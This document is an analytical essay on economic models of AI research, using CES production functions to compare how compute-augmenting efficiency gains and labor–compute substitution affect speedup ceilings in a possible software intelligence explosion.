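# Compute-augmenting progress versus labor–compute substitution in models of AI research

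## Compute, researchers and the limit on research speed

AI research has two main inputs. Cognitive labor (L) is the work of choosing questions, writing code and interpreting results. Humans used to do all of it, but AI systems now do a growing share. Research compute (K) is the computing power a lab uses for experiments, as opposed to final training runs or serving customers. Economic models of AI research describe how the two inputs combine to produce progress. These models matter because labor may soon become abundant, while the stock of chips grows only as fast as factories can build them. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the codebase of their developer, Anthropic, in September 2026.

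If AI systems improve AI software, and better software supplies more and better AI researchers, progress might accelerate without added hardware, in what is called a software intelligence explosion. The usual objection is that experiments need compute, so past some point extra researchers using the same chips would add very little. The strength of this objection depends on how much experimental work a unit of compute yields and on how readily labor can replace compute. People often conflate these two factors, but they have different consequences.

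### What an experiment uses

An AI experiment usually involves training a model and measuring its performance. Suppose a researcher thinks a change to a network's design will make training cheaper. She trains a small model with the change and a matching model without it, on the same data, and compares their errors. If the change helps, she repeats the comparison at several larger sizes, because an idea that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. The lab risks the change in an expensive run only after these comparisons. Every step requires computation, because existing theory is too weak for her to predict the results without running the experiments.

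This exploratory work takes up most of the computing budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, say it includes experiments at various scales, synthetic data, tests of ideas before a final run, and models that the company never releases. They estimate that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, the latter two both Chinese companies. The estimates depend on assumed chip prices and utilization rates, but final runs would still account for a minority of spending under any reasonable assumptions.

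More researchers could get more out of a fixed compute budget. They could choose better ideas, design smaller tests, catch bugs before a run starts and stop failing runs early. The sceptic argues that these savings run out. Once every experiment is about as well designed as it can be, another million AI researchers would have no compute to test their ideas. Ideas also get harder to find. If each improvement takes more experiments than the last, progress will slow in a lab with fixed hardware, even if its experiments are perfectly designed. The argument for a stall needs both a limit on research speed and, separately, a gradual slowdown at that limit.

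### Complements, substitutes and the CES function

Suppose a bakery has one oven and one mixing machine. If the owner hires more people, they can replace the mixer by kneading dough by hand, but once the oven is full, they can only shape loaves that can't be baked yet. Labor is therefore a substitute for the mixer and a complement to the oven. The dispute about AI research is over whether experimental compute is more like the mixer or the oven.

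Economists measure the difference with the elasticity of substitution (σ), the percentage change in the cost-minimizing compute–labor ratio when the relative price of compute and labor changes by 1%. If chips become 10% cheaper relative to researchers and σ is 0.7, a lab that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to labor by about 7%. That is less than the fall in price, so compute's share of the budget shrinks. If σ is 2, the ratio rises by about 20% and compute's share grows. Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

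The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function is a formula for research effort in which σ is the same at every mix of inputs:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1−ρ)

Here Y is research effort, α is the weight on compute (between 0 and 1), and ρ sets the substitutability. At ρ = 1 the function is a weighted sum, and labor can replace compute at a constant rate without limit. As ρ approaches 0, the function approaches the Cobb–Douglas form, K^α × L^(1−α), with σ equal to 1. When ρ is negative, compute and labor are complements. As ρ approaches minus infinity, Y approaches the smaller of K and L, and the contribution of extra units of the more plentiful input falls to zero. For any ρ, doubling both inputs doubles Y.

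Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the same function in terms of σ and use it in an equation for how fast algorithms improve. They raise research effort to an exponent λ, which is at most 1 because many people working in parallel get in each other's way. The ceilings on research speed cited in the debate assume that λ is 1, so doubling the effort doubles the pace of progress at a given state of the algorithms. A smaller λ would lower all of these ceilings.

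### Deriving the ceiling

Hold K fixed and let L grow without limit. When ρ is negative, L^ρ is 1 divided by a positive power of L, so it shrinks toward zero. The labor term drops out of the bracket, which leaves

Y_max = [αK^ρ]^(1/ρ) = α^(1/ρ) × K

If we choose units so that today's compute and labor both equal 1, today's effort is [α + (1−α)]^(1/ρ), which is 1 for any ρ. The speedup ceiling, the largest multiple of today's research pace that unlimited labor can reach on fixed compute, is therefore α^(1/ρ) when ρ is negative. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 0.5^(−5) = 32. When ρ is zero or positive, enough labor can reach any pace.

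Tom Davidson calculated these ceilings, with α set to 0.5, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he describes as rough. The table gives his values. It also includes a ceiling for ρ = −0.4 and a column for the pace that a thousandfold increase in labor would bring, both calculated from the same formula.

| ρ | σ | Speedup ceiling | Pace with 1,000 times today's labor |
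|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2.0 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 3.8 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 5.7 | 4.9 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 10 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 102 | 13 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 | 18 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 32 |

The ceiling on research speed is extremely sensitive to ρ when ρ is near zero. Raising ρ from −0.2 to −0.1 multiplies the ceiling by 32, but it changes σ only from 0.83 to 0.91, a difference few empirical studies could detect.

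The last column shows that research can stay far below its ceiling for a long time. At ρ = −0.2, even a millionfold increase in labor yields a pace of about 24, against a ceiling of 32. Davidson draws on this slow approach to argue that values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar predictions until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude (a factor of 100,000), so compute would hardly hold back the early stages of an intelligence explosion. That seems somewhat generous. With ten times the labor, the paces are close, at 2.8 for ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 for ρ = 0, but with a thousand times the labor they are 10 and 32, a factor of three apart.

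### The manufacturing estimate

The dispute over ceilings began with *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which argued that AI will earn most of its value in ordinary work across the economy. The article, by the AI research institute Epoch AI, also discussed the possibility of runaway progress in AI software. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that a runaway was about as likely as not if researcher effort were the only input. It now called that assumption most likely incorrect, since research also needs data from experiments. Of the software fields it had examined, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, each at around three to four times a year. This match suggests that experiments matter, but Epoch AI acknowledged that it cannot show how far researchers could have made up for a lack of them.

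Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so it used one from US manufacturing. The economists Oberfield and Raval had estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital there is 0.7. On Epoch AI's reading, complementarity of that strength would make a software-only acceleration die out before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Further progress would then depend on the physical work of obtaining more chips. Epoch AI called all of its evidence low in quality and could not rule out a σ of 1 or higher. It concluded that, without better data, one should by default treat a software-only explosion as unlikely.

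Epoch AI also pointed out that software libraries and coding tools have automated a good deal of research programming over the years, and no explosion followed. This is mostly evidence about how research tasks complement one another, as Epoch AI noted, and much less about whether researchers as a group can replace experiments.

Epoch AI did not show how σ = 0.7 leads to a stall within one order of magnitude, so Davidson had to reconstruct the calculation. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to ρ of about −0.4, and with α at 0.5 the ceiling is then roughly six times today's pace. (Without rounding, ρ is −0.43 and the ceiling is 5.0.) But a ceiling on pace does not by itself limit how far progress can go. A lab that kept improving its algorithms at six times the present rate would pass a tenfold improvement quite soon. Progress stalls early only if the difficulty of finding new ideas also rises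 fast enough to bring the pace back down while labor can no longer raise it.

Davidson's main reply is that low values of ρ imply an implausibly low ceiling on the research speedup. He has heard that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling somewhere between about 2-fold and 100-fold. He finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, so he rejects values of ρ below about −0.3, and he has milder doubts about any ceiling below 30. If trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived at a lab tomorrow, they could shrink its experiments, tune every layer of its software, propose much better algorithms and abandon hopeless runs early. After discussing this with AI researchers, Davidson finds it implausible that all this would speed up research only fivefold. Many of these methods have no counterpart in a washing-machine factory, so a manufacturing estimate may well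 overstate the bottleneck. He also gives separate reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research, including that the extra workers in economic data are never smarter or faster ones.

This is a judgment about the quantity in dispute, so a sceptic can reject it. Davidson acknowledges that someone could accept a low ceiling, and he thinks that position deserves exploring. But anyone who applies ρ = −0.4 to AI research with α at 0.5 has to believe that no amount of intelligence, at any speed, could make progress six times as fast as today's using today's chips.

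His warning about extrapolation is harder to dismiss. Economists often estimate ρ in settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise labor by several orders of magnitude. They use the CES form largely because it is convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range. With α at 0.5 and compute fixed, doubling labor raises research effort by a factor of 1.38 if ρ is −0.4, 1.40 if ρ is −0.2, and 1.41 if ρ is 0. Any realistic measurement error would be larger than those differences. Yet as labor grows without limit, the ceilings on that factor are 5.7, 32 and infinity, respectively. An accurate study of factories could therefore carry almost no information about the effect of a millionfold increase in labor. The warning applies equally to optimists, because the true curve could just as well flatten sooner than the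 fitted one.

Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10–40%. He defines an explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it) within a year and without more hardware. Epoch AI gave no number, so it is hard to tell how much the two disagree. Whitfill and Wu have since estimated σ from AI companies' own spending, and got opposite results from two versions of the model.

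### Why the starting point matters

All the ceilings in the table assume α = 0.5 and K = L = 1, which effectively means that compute and labor matter equally today. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* challenged this assumption with a thought experiment. In it, the world has all of today's compute but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as able as the median employee of an AI company but thinks ten times more slowly. Someone in that world could set K = L = 1 and ρ = −0.4 and conclude that billions of superintelligences would make AI progress only about four times faster than Bob. (The formula gives 5.7, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) Yet real labs, staffed by ordinary humans, obviously make progress far more than four times as fast as Bob would.

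The error in Bob's world lies in giving the two inputs equal importance. Bob has vastly more compute than he can use, so an extra chip is worth next to nothing to him and an extra colleague is worth a great deal. To put a number on that, define the compute share (s_K) as the percentage rise in research effort from 1% more compute. For the CES function it is

s_K = αK^ρ / [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]

Dividing the maximum effort α^(1/ρ) × K by today's effort gives the general speedup ceiling, s_K^(1/ρ). When K = L = 1, s_K equals α, and the ceiling reduces to the earlier formula. The general formula is safer to use because s_K, unlike α, does not depend on the units used to count chips and researchers.

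Suppose today's lab has a thousand researchers, equal labor and compute shares, and ρ = −0.4. Bob, one slow person working alone on the same chips, supplies a ten-thousandth of the lab's labor. His compute share is about 0.025, and unlimited labor would raise his pace by a factor of roughly 10,600. The real lab already runs about 1,900 times as fast as Bob and could go 5.7 times faster still, which gives the same ceiling. For a given stock of chips, the maximum pace with unlimited labor is the same however much labor the lab starts with, but a lab that starts with more labor is already closer to it.

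The function treats its inputs symmetrically, so the example also works with labor and compute swapped. The commenter imagined today's employees with one man and an abacus as their only compute. In the general form, unlimited compute with fixed labor has a ceiling of (1−s_K)^(1/ρ), and with an abacus s_K is so close to 1 that this ceiling is enormous. The careless reasoning would instead imply that modern graphics processors would speed the employees up only about fourfold.

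Davidson replied that he had deliberately assumed a balanced start. Labs pay very high salaries for top researchers, and researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input can be close to worthless at the margin. A company that employed only Bob would pay nothing for more chips. This answers the charge of confusion and makes α = 0.5 a rough, checkable claim about present-day labs.

Davidson conceded more to the commenter's historical point. In the 13 years since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by around eight orders of magnitude, and frontier labor by three or four. With ρ at −0.4, a ten-thousandfold change in the ratio of compute to labor changes their shares drastically. If the shares are equal now, compute's share in 2012 would have been about 0.98, and extra researchers would have been nearly useless. The commenter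 doubted that, and Davidson agreed that the objection counts against the simple model and favors a ρ above −0.2. He thought the objection was weaker if the scarce input is the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs, since that number has changed much less.

### Today's compute share

One way to estimate s_K is from a company's accounts. If a lab minimizes its costs, the last dollar it spends on each input brings the same gain, and compute's share of its research spending equals s_K. In a forum exchange about his estimates, Whitfill cited a report by the technology publication The Information that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. That puts s_K at 1/1.7, or about 0.59. At ρ = −0.2, the formula raises s_K to the power −5, so increasing s_K from 0.5 to 0.59 lowers the ceiling from 32 to about 14.

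The figure of $1 billion is probably too low. According to Epoch AI, it is the cost of research compute that OpenAI spread over several years in its books. Epoch AI assumes a two-year schedule, which would put the amount incurred in 2024 at $2 billion. OpenAI reported a further $3 billion for training, and outsiders don't know how the company divided spending between training and research. Final training runs accounted for only about $500 million of this combined $5 billion. If the remaining $4.5 billion all went on experiments and related work, compute's share was 0.87.

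| Assumption about the compute share | s_K | Ceiling at ρ = −0.4 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0.50 | 5.7 | 32 |
| OpenAI 2024, $1.0 billion of research compute | 0.59 | 3.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI 2024, $2.0 billion | 0.74 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| OpenAI 2024, $4.5 billion | 0.87 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

Other companies have similar compute shares. According to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending, MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff in the first three quarters of 2025, a share of 0.75. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of that year, a share of 0.72. At ρ = −0.2, the ceilings would be about 4.3 and 5.3. The compute figures include final training runs, which inflates the shares somewhat, but the staff figures include people who do no research, which lowers them.

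This evidence is becoming outdated. OpenAI's spending on research and development reached about $19 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $34 billion last year*. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of $12.65 billion in operating expenses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, but the $7.33 billion includes the cost of serving customers. The boundary between labor and compute is also blurring, because coding agents do cognitive labor but run on chips. OpenAI researchers' spending on these agents is doubling roughly every month, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. In the CES function, coding agents belong under L, so counting them as compute overstates s_K.

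Labs may also fail to minimize costs. Another commenter on the forum copy was inclined to think that they underspend on people relative to hardware, for historical and cultural reasons. If so, an extra dollar spent on researchers produces more research than an extra dollar spent on chips, the true s_K is below the spending share, and the ceiling is higher than an estimate based on that share.

These corrections matter for Davidson's argument because a belief about the ceiling determines ρ only once compute's share is known. A ceiling of at least 10 requires ρ above −0.30 if the shares are equal, above −0.23 if compute's share is 0.59, and above −0.13 if it is 0.74. Anyone who shares Davidson's intuition about trillions of superintelligent researchers and also accepts the larger estimates of compute spending should conclude that labor and compute are very nearly Cobb–Douglas. Keeping ρ at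 −0.2 with those same estimates implies that today's labs are already within a factor of five of the fastest research their chips will support.

Even so, that limit depends on how research is done as well as on the stock of chips, so it can change without anyone buying hardware. Better algorithms might let a lab run more experiments on each unit of compute. Labor might also become a better substitute for compute, so that researchers can answer some questions by reasoning, or with much smaller experiments than they once needed.

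## Efficiency gains that stretch each unit of compute

Davidson's research note for Forethought argues against treating the supply of experiments as fixed. Labs want compute so they can run experiments, and when their algorithms become twice as efficient, they can run twice as many on the same chips, as long as the models in those experiments stay at the same level of capability. Davidson concludes that one should either raise the estimate of ρ or keep ρ and count experiments instead of compute. He treats these as two ways to make the same adjustment, but they are different models, and only counting experiments fits his argument. Getting twice as many experiments out of a chip increases the quantity of an input without changing how well researchers could manage with fewer experiments.

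### Two efficiency indices

To count experiments instead of chips, multiply each input in the CES function by an index of how much research work one unit of it does:

Y = [α(A_K K)^ρ + (1−α)(A_L L)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

A_K is the efficiency index on compute. When it rises from 1 to 10, K units of compute do the research work that 10 times as many units did before. A_L is the same kind of index for cognitive labor. It rises when AI researchers become more capable or cheaper to run. Both indices equal 1 today, so the formula reduces to the earlier one.

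Economists call this kind of progress factor-augmenting because it has the same effect as having more of the factor, or input. The term belongs to a theory of why new technology favors some inputs over others, which Daron Acemoglu set out in *Directed Technical Change* (2002). His lecture notes, *Economic Growth Lectures 12 and 13* (2016), define a technology as augmenting an input if it enters the production function only by multiplying that input.

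If ρ is negative and labor grows without limit, the labor term drops out of the bracket as before, which leaves

Y_max = α^(1/ρ) × A_K × K

The ceiling therefore rises in proportion to A_K. A_L doesn't affect it, because the term that A_L multiplied went to zero. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, a tenfold rise in A_K lifts the ceiling from 5.7 to 57, while a tenfold rise in A_L leaves it at 5.7. The next table gives the pace of research for the same α and ρ at several amounts of labor, with compute fixed.

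| Labor (today = 1) | No efficiency gain | Tenfold A_L | Tenfold A_K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 39 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 55 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 5.7 | 57 |

At today's balance of inputs, raising A_K has the same effect as raising A_L by the same factor. With 1,000 times more labor, a tenfold increase in A_K raises the pace from 4.9 to 39, while a tenfold increase in A_L barely changes it. The gain from A_K is eightfold rather than tenfold because the same researchers must oversee ten times as many experiments. Each experiment gets the attention it would get in a lab with 100 times today's labor, where the pace is 3.9, so running ten times as many gives a pace of 39. The shortfall from tenfold shrinks as labor becomes more plentiful.

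Neither index changes σ, the elasticity of substitution. This elasticity compares percentage changes, so it does not depend on the units used to count compute, and a rise in A_K amounts to making each unit larger. After a tenfold gain, the lab has more effective compute, but compute and labor are exactly as hard to substitute for one another as before.

Much of the disagreement about ceilings therefore comes from where models apply efficiency gains. Whitfill and Wu imagine an AI system that can fully replace a human researcher. The number of copies a lab can run is its inference compute (the compute that runs trained models), multiplied by the quality of its algorithms and divided by the compute each copy needs. Research compute enters their function as a raw quantity, with no multiplier for efficiency. Better algorithms thus supply more researchers but don't reduce the compute an experiment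 needs, so all progress in this model is labor-augmenting. When σ is below 1, research effort stays under a fixed limit however good the algorithms get. The limit stays fixed because the model assumes, without testing it, that better algorithms don't make experiments more efficient.

The word "efficiency" can also mislead here. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses it for the research output that an AI system produces per unit of inference compute, which is A_L in the notation used here. The paper models research as a large set of complementary tasks, only some of which AI can do. In this model, efficiency gains alone eventually stall because the remaining tasks still need people. With Tadepalli's calibrated elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, if AI can do half of them, research output can reach at most about 5.9 times what the human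 researchers produce alone, even if the AI systems become infinitely efficient. Again, the scarce input limits output however much the plentiful one improves. But the scarce input in this model is people, and Tadepalli deliberately leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments.

### Why the relief comes later

Even if abundant AI researchers find ways to raise A_K, at any given moment labor has not replaced compute.

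The lab with 1,000 times today's labor and ρ = −0.4 has a pace of 4.9. If it lost more than about 14% of its chips, no number of extra researchers could restore that pace, because the ceiling would have dropped below 4.9. Suppose some of its researchers spend six months on a training method that halves the compute each experiment needs. During those months the lab is as short of compute as ever, and the project uses some of it. Once the method works, A_K is 2. The lab could then give up half its chips and keep its old pace with the same staff, or keep them all and raise its pace to 9.3. At the new pace it would depend on its chips just as before, and extra researchers still could not make up for losing half of them.

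Researchers can also save compute by designing and choosing experiments more carefully, but this is ordinary substitution of labor for compute, and the lab has to put in the extra labor for every experiment. A better training method only has to be developed once, and it reduces the compute needed for every later experiment.

Economists describe the difference in terms of flows and stocks. Research effort is a flow, measured per month, while A_K is a stock that past research has built up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) draws AI research as a network of arrows, with one kind for relationships that hold at each moment and another for a flow that accumulates into a stock. It defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. A simple measure it uses is the training time needed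 to match the prediction error of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Algorithmic progress cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The savings from research done in 2020 remain available without anyone repeating that research, although how much of this progress also reduces the compute needed for experiments is a separate question.

Whitfill and Wu think the stock of algorithms probably loses value as labs scale up their training, since a method that suits a small model may work poorly on a much larger one. They leave this out of their equations. The problem should be milder on fixed hardware, because training runs could then grow only as fast as labs redirected existing chips to them.

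### What one percent more efficiency is worth

A_K and K enter the function only as a product, so 1% more efficiency is worth exactly as much as 1% more chips. The gain is therefore the compute share, which with the indices included becomes

s_K = α(A_K K)^ρ / [α(A_K K)^ρ + (1−α)(A_L L)^ρ]

The gain from 1% more A_L is the remainder, 1 − s_K.

With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the compute share is 0.50 today, and a thousandfold increase in labor raises it to 0.94. A 1% increase in A_K then raises the pace of research by 0.94%, while a 1% increase in A_L raises it by only 0.06%. Stretching compute therefore matters most when compute is the tightest constraint. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries shortened the training of large language models by 1%. If the same saving applied to a lab's experiments, it would raise the research pace by about 0.5% today and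 by nearly twice that after the increase in labor. As A_K keeps rising, the compute share falls again, reaching 0.86 after a tenfold gain.

The estimates of s_K from company accounts rely on a rule that Cunningham and colleagues prove. In a cost-minimizing lab, spending on an input is proportional to its marginal product (the extra output from one more unit) times its quantity. If doubling all inputs doubles output, these amounts add up to total output by Euler's theorem, so each input's share of spending equals the percentage rise in output from 1% more of it. Cunningham and colleagues argue that even if a lab misjudges its inputs, its spending shows what it believes about their marginal products.

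Research effort therefore grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending. In their rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues assume that the number of researchers and the compute for experiments each triple every year, so research effort would also triple, whatever the spending shares. This average counts compute as a raw quantity. If each unit of compute also yielded three times as many experiments every year, a lab that started with equal shares would see its research effort grow about fivefold in the first year, while an estimate based only on headcounts and chips would still show it tripling.

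### The effect on demand for compute

Progress that augments compute does not necessarily make compute more valuable relative to labor. Economists call progress that does so "biased" toward compute. In Acemoglu's definition, progress is biased toward an input if it raises that input's marginal product relative to the other's, with the quantities of both held fixed.

For the CES function, the ratio of the marginal products is

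MP_K / MP_L = [α/(1−α)] × (A_K/A_L)^ρ × (K/L)^(ρ−1)

*Economic Growth Lecture 11* (Acemoglu, 2020) gives an equivalent formula for skilled and unskilled workers. The effect of A_K depends on the sign of ρ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a rise in A_K lowers compute's marginal product relative to labor's. At ρ = −0.4, a tenfold rise multiplies this ratio by 0.40. When σ is above 1, a rise in A_K increases the ratio, and at σ = 2 a tenfold rise multiplies it by 3.2. Compute-augmenting progress is thus biased toward labor when the inputs are complements and toward compute when they are substitutes. *14.452 Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, 2024) notes the same reversal for inputs in general.

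Suppose the bakery's oven starts to bake twice as fast. The staff can't shape loaves quickly enough to fill it, so hiring another worker becomes more valuable relative to buying another oven. If the mixing machine becomes twice as fast instead, the owner has less use for people who knead by hand, and buying a second mixer becomes more valuable relative to hiring another worker.

Spending moves in the same direction. Start from equal shares at ρ = −0.4 and raise A_K tenfold. If the quantities of compute and labor stay fixed and their prices adjust, compute's share of the budget falls from 0.50 to 0.28. If instead prices stay fixed and the lab chooses its quantities, the cost-minimizing ratio is

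K/L = [α/(1−α)]^σ × (A_K/A_L)^(σ−1) × (p_K/p_L)^(−σ)

where p_K and p_L are the prices of compute and labor. The lab now holds about half as much compute per unit of labor, and compute's share falls to 0.34. At σ = 2 the share rises instead, to 0.76 with fixed quantities and 0.91 with fixed prices. The exponent on the price ratio is −σ whatever values the indices take, which confirms that efficiency gains leave the elasticity alone.

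Labs would still have reason to want more chips. Acemoglu's *Equilibrium Bias of Technology* separates relative bias from absolute bias, which is the effect of a technology on an input's own marginal product. In the lab with 1,000 times today's labor, a tenfold rise in A_K makes an extra chip 7.4 times as productive and an extra researcher 19 times as productive, so compute's marginal product falls only relative to labor's. In general, a rise in A_K increases compute's own marginal product as long as the compute share is above 1 − σ, or 0.29 at ρ = −0.4. The shares estimated from company accounts run from 0.59 to 0.87, so a lab in that range would find each additional chip more useful after its experiments became more efficient.

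The same logic affects which efficiency gains a lab looks for. *Directed Technical Change* describes two forces that steer innovation. High prices for scarce inputs encourage inventors to augment those inputs, while the larger market for abundant inputs encourages them to augment those instead. The first force is stronger when the elasticity of substitution is below 1. Acemoglu's model describes firms that sell machines to a whole economy, so it applies to a single lab only by analogy. But the compute share supports the same conclusion without his model. In the lab with abundant labor, 1% more A_K is worth about 16 times as much as 1% more A_L. Unless savings on experiments are also about 16 times as hard to find, that lab should have most of its researchers look for them.

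### When the elasticity equals one

At σ = 1 the augmented function becomes

Y = A_K^α × A_L^(1−α) × K^α × L^(1−α)

The two indices now combine into a single multiplier in front of the inputs. With α = 0.5, a tenfold rise in A_K has the same effect as a tenfold rise in A_L, or as a change that makes the whole lab 3.2 times as productive. This holds at every mix of compute and labor, so no data on output or spending could distinguish the three changes. The compute share stays at α throughout. Acemoglu (2003), in *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change*, makes the same observation about whole economies, where an elasticity of 1 means that technology alone fixes the shares of capital and labor. Output also has no ceiling that A_K could raise.

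The two kinds of progress become harder to tell apart as σ approaches 1. The table shows how much each kind would speed up a lab that already has 1,000 times today's labor, with α = 0.5 and compute fixed.

| ρ | σ | Compute share | Speedup from tenfold A_K | Speedup from tenfold A_L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 9.9 | 1.0 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 5.7 | 1.5 |
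| −0.1 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.03 | 1.1 | 9.6 |

If compute and labor are substitutes, as in the last row, a lab with abundant labor gains little from experiments that need less compute. Across Davidson's preferred range for ρ, from −0.2 to 0, a tenfold gain in A_K speeds up such a lab by a factor of between 5.7 (at ρ = −0.2) and 3.2 (at ρ = 0). The ceilings vary far more over the same range, from 32 to infinity. Someone unsure about ρ within that range can therefore be fairly confident about the value of the tenfold gain, despite having almost no idea where the lab's ceiling lies.

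## A change in the elasticity of substitution itself

Gains in A_K and A_L don't change σ, but σ rises when a lab finds new ways to use labor where it used to need compute. In the bakery, a faster oven is a gain in A_K. A recipe for flatbread that a worker can bake over an open fire, with constant tending, is closer to a rise in σ. The bakery has no reason to use the recipe when oven and staff are in balance, but the recipe becomes very useful if fifty extra workers turn up and the oven is full.

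Suppose we plot the pace of research against the amount of labor, with compute fixed. A gain in A_K raises the whole curve, including the lab's current point. A rise in σ doesn't change the current point or the slope there, but it bends the curve upward on either side.

### Why the curves need a common baseline

Changing ρ also changes the model's estimate of today's research effort, unless the modeller holds that estimate fixed. Suppose an analyst measures compute in units that make today's K equal to 100, while L is 1 and α is 0.5. At ρ = −0.4, the CES formula gives a research effort of 3.9. If she changes ρ alone, to −0.2, it gives 6.0. The lab seems to have sped up by 53%, although it has the same chips and staff and has not yet replaced any compute with labor.

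Pitchford showed in 1960 that raising the elasticity of substitution, σ, while holding the function's other parameters fixed also makes the inputs more efficient. An analyst who does this mixes a gain in efficiency into what she calls a change in substitutability. De La Grandville (1989), in *In Quest of the Slutsky Diamond*, introduced the remedy, called normalization. Miyagiwa and Papageorgiou (2001), in *Elasticity of Substitution and Growth*, describe the procedure for an economy with capital and labor. The modeller picks baseline values for capital per worker, output per worker and the rate at which one input can replace the other. She then solves for the other parameters separately for each σ, so that every curve passes through the baseline with the same slope.

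For the CES function, the procedure amounts to dividing each quantity by its baseline value:

Y/Y₀ = [α(K/K₀)^ρ + (1−α)(L/L₀)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight α is then compute's share at the baseline, whatever ρ is. Without normalization, the weight also depends on the units of measurement. *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions* (Embrey, 2019) gives the example of a goldsmith who spends half her budget on gold and half on skilled labor. At ρ = −1, the weight on gold is 0.99 if she measures gold in grams and 0.0001 if she measures it in tonnes. Setting K = L = 1 for today's lab avoids the problem, as long as α is today's compute share.

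Once the curves share a baseline, a higher σ gives more output at every other mix of inputs. Whether it also speeds up growth depends on how output feeds back into the inputs. De La Grandville and Klump (2000), in *Economic Growth and the Elasticity of Substitution*, proved that in the standard Solow growth model, where people save a fixed fraction of all income, a country with a higher σ has more capital and output per worker. Miyagiwa and Papageorgiou found that this result can reverse if people save only out of wages, because easy substitution lets capital take a larger share of income.

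### A small effect near the baseline

A formula that approximates the CES function near the baseline shows how much σ matters there. Taking logarithms and expanding to second order around K = L = 1 gives

ln Y ≈ α ln K + (1−α) ln L + ½ρα(1−α)(ln K/L)²

Embrey derives the version for any number of inputs. The first two terms are the Cobb–Douglas function, and ρ appears only in the last term. Economists call this quadratic form the translog. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) uses it for compute and scientists because it is linear in its parameters, so ordinary regression can estimate them.

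When K and L are equal, the last term is zero and ρ has no effect. Otherwise, the effect grows with the square of the log imbalance. With α = 0.5, raising ρ from −0.4 to −0.2 adds 0.025 × (ln K/L)² to ln Y. Starting from K = L, if labor doubles, the higher ρ raises Y by 1.2%. If labor grows tenfold, the gain is about 14% (13% under the exact CES formula). If labor grows a hundredfold, the log imbalance is twice as large as in the tenfold case, so the approximate effect on ln Y quadruples. That implies a gain of 70%, while the exact gain is 53%.

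A_K multiplies K, so it adds α ln A_K to the first term and speeds up today's lab even if labor and compute are perfectly balanced. A lab could therefore notice an improvement in A_K immediately, but could miss a change in σ, however large, until the inputs became unbalanced.

The effect also depends on the factor α(1−α), which is 0.25 when the shares are equal but only 0.11 when compute's share is 0.87, the highest of the estimates from OpenAI's accounts. At that share, a given rise in ρ has less than half the effect near the baseline that it has with equal shares. When compute accounts for most of the value, extra labor adds little even if it substitutes fairly well.

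The approximation is good for a tenfold increase in labor but useless for a millionfold one. At ρ = −0.4 and a million times today's labor, the exact pace is 5.6, but the approximation gives 0.07, which would mean that the extra researchers had nearly stopped progress.

### The two changes side by side

The next table uses the exact formula with α = 0.5 and compute fixed. It starts from ρ = −0.4 and compares a tenfold gain in A_K with a rise in ρ to −0.2 or 0.

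| Labor (today = 1) | Baseline, ρ = −0.4 | Tenfold A_K, ρ = −0.4 | ρ raised to −0.2 | ρ raised to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.4 | 10 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 39 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.6 | 55 | 24 | 1,000 |
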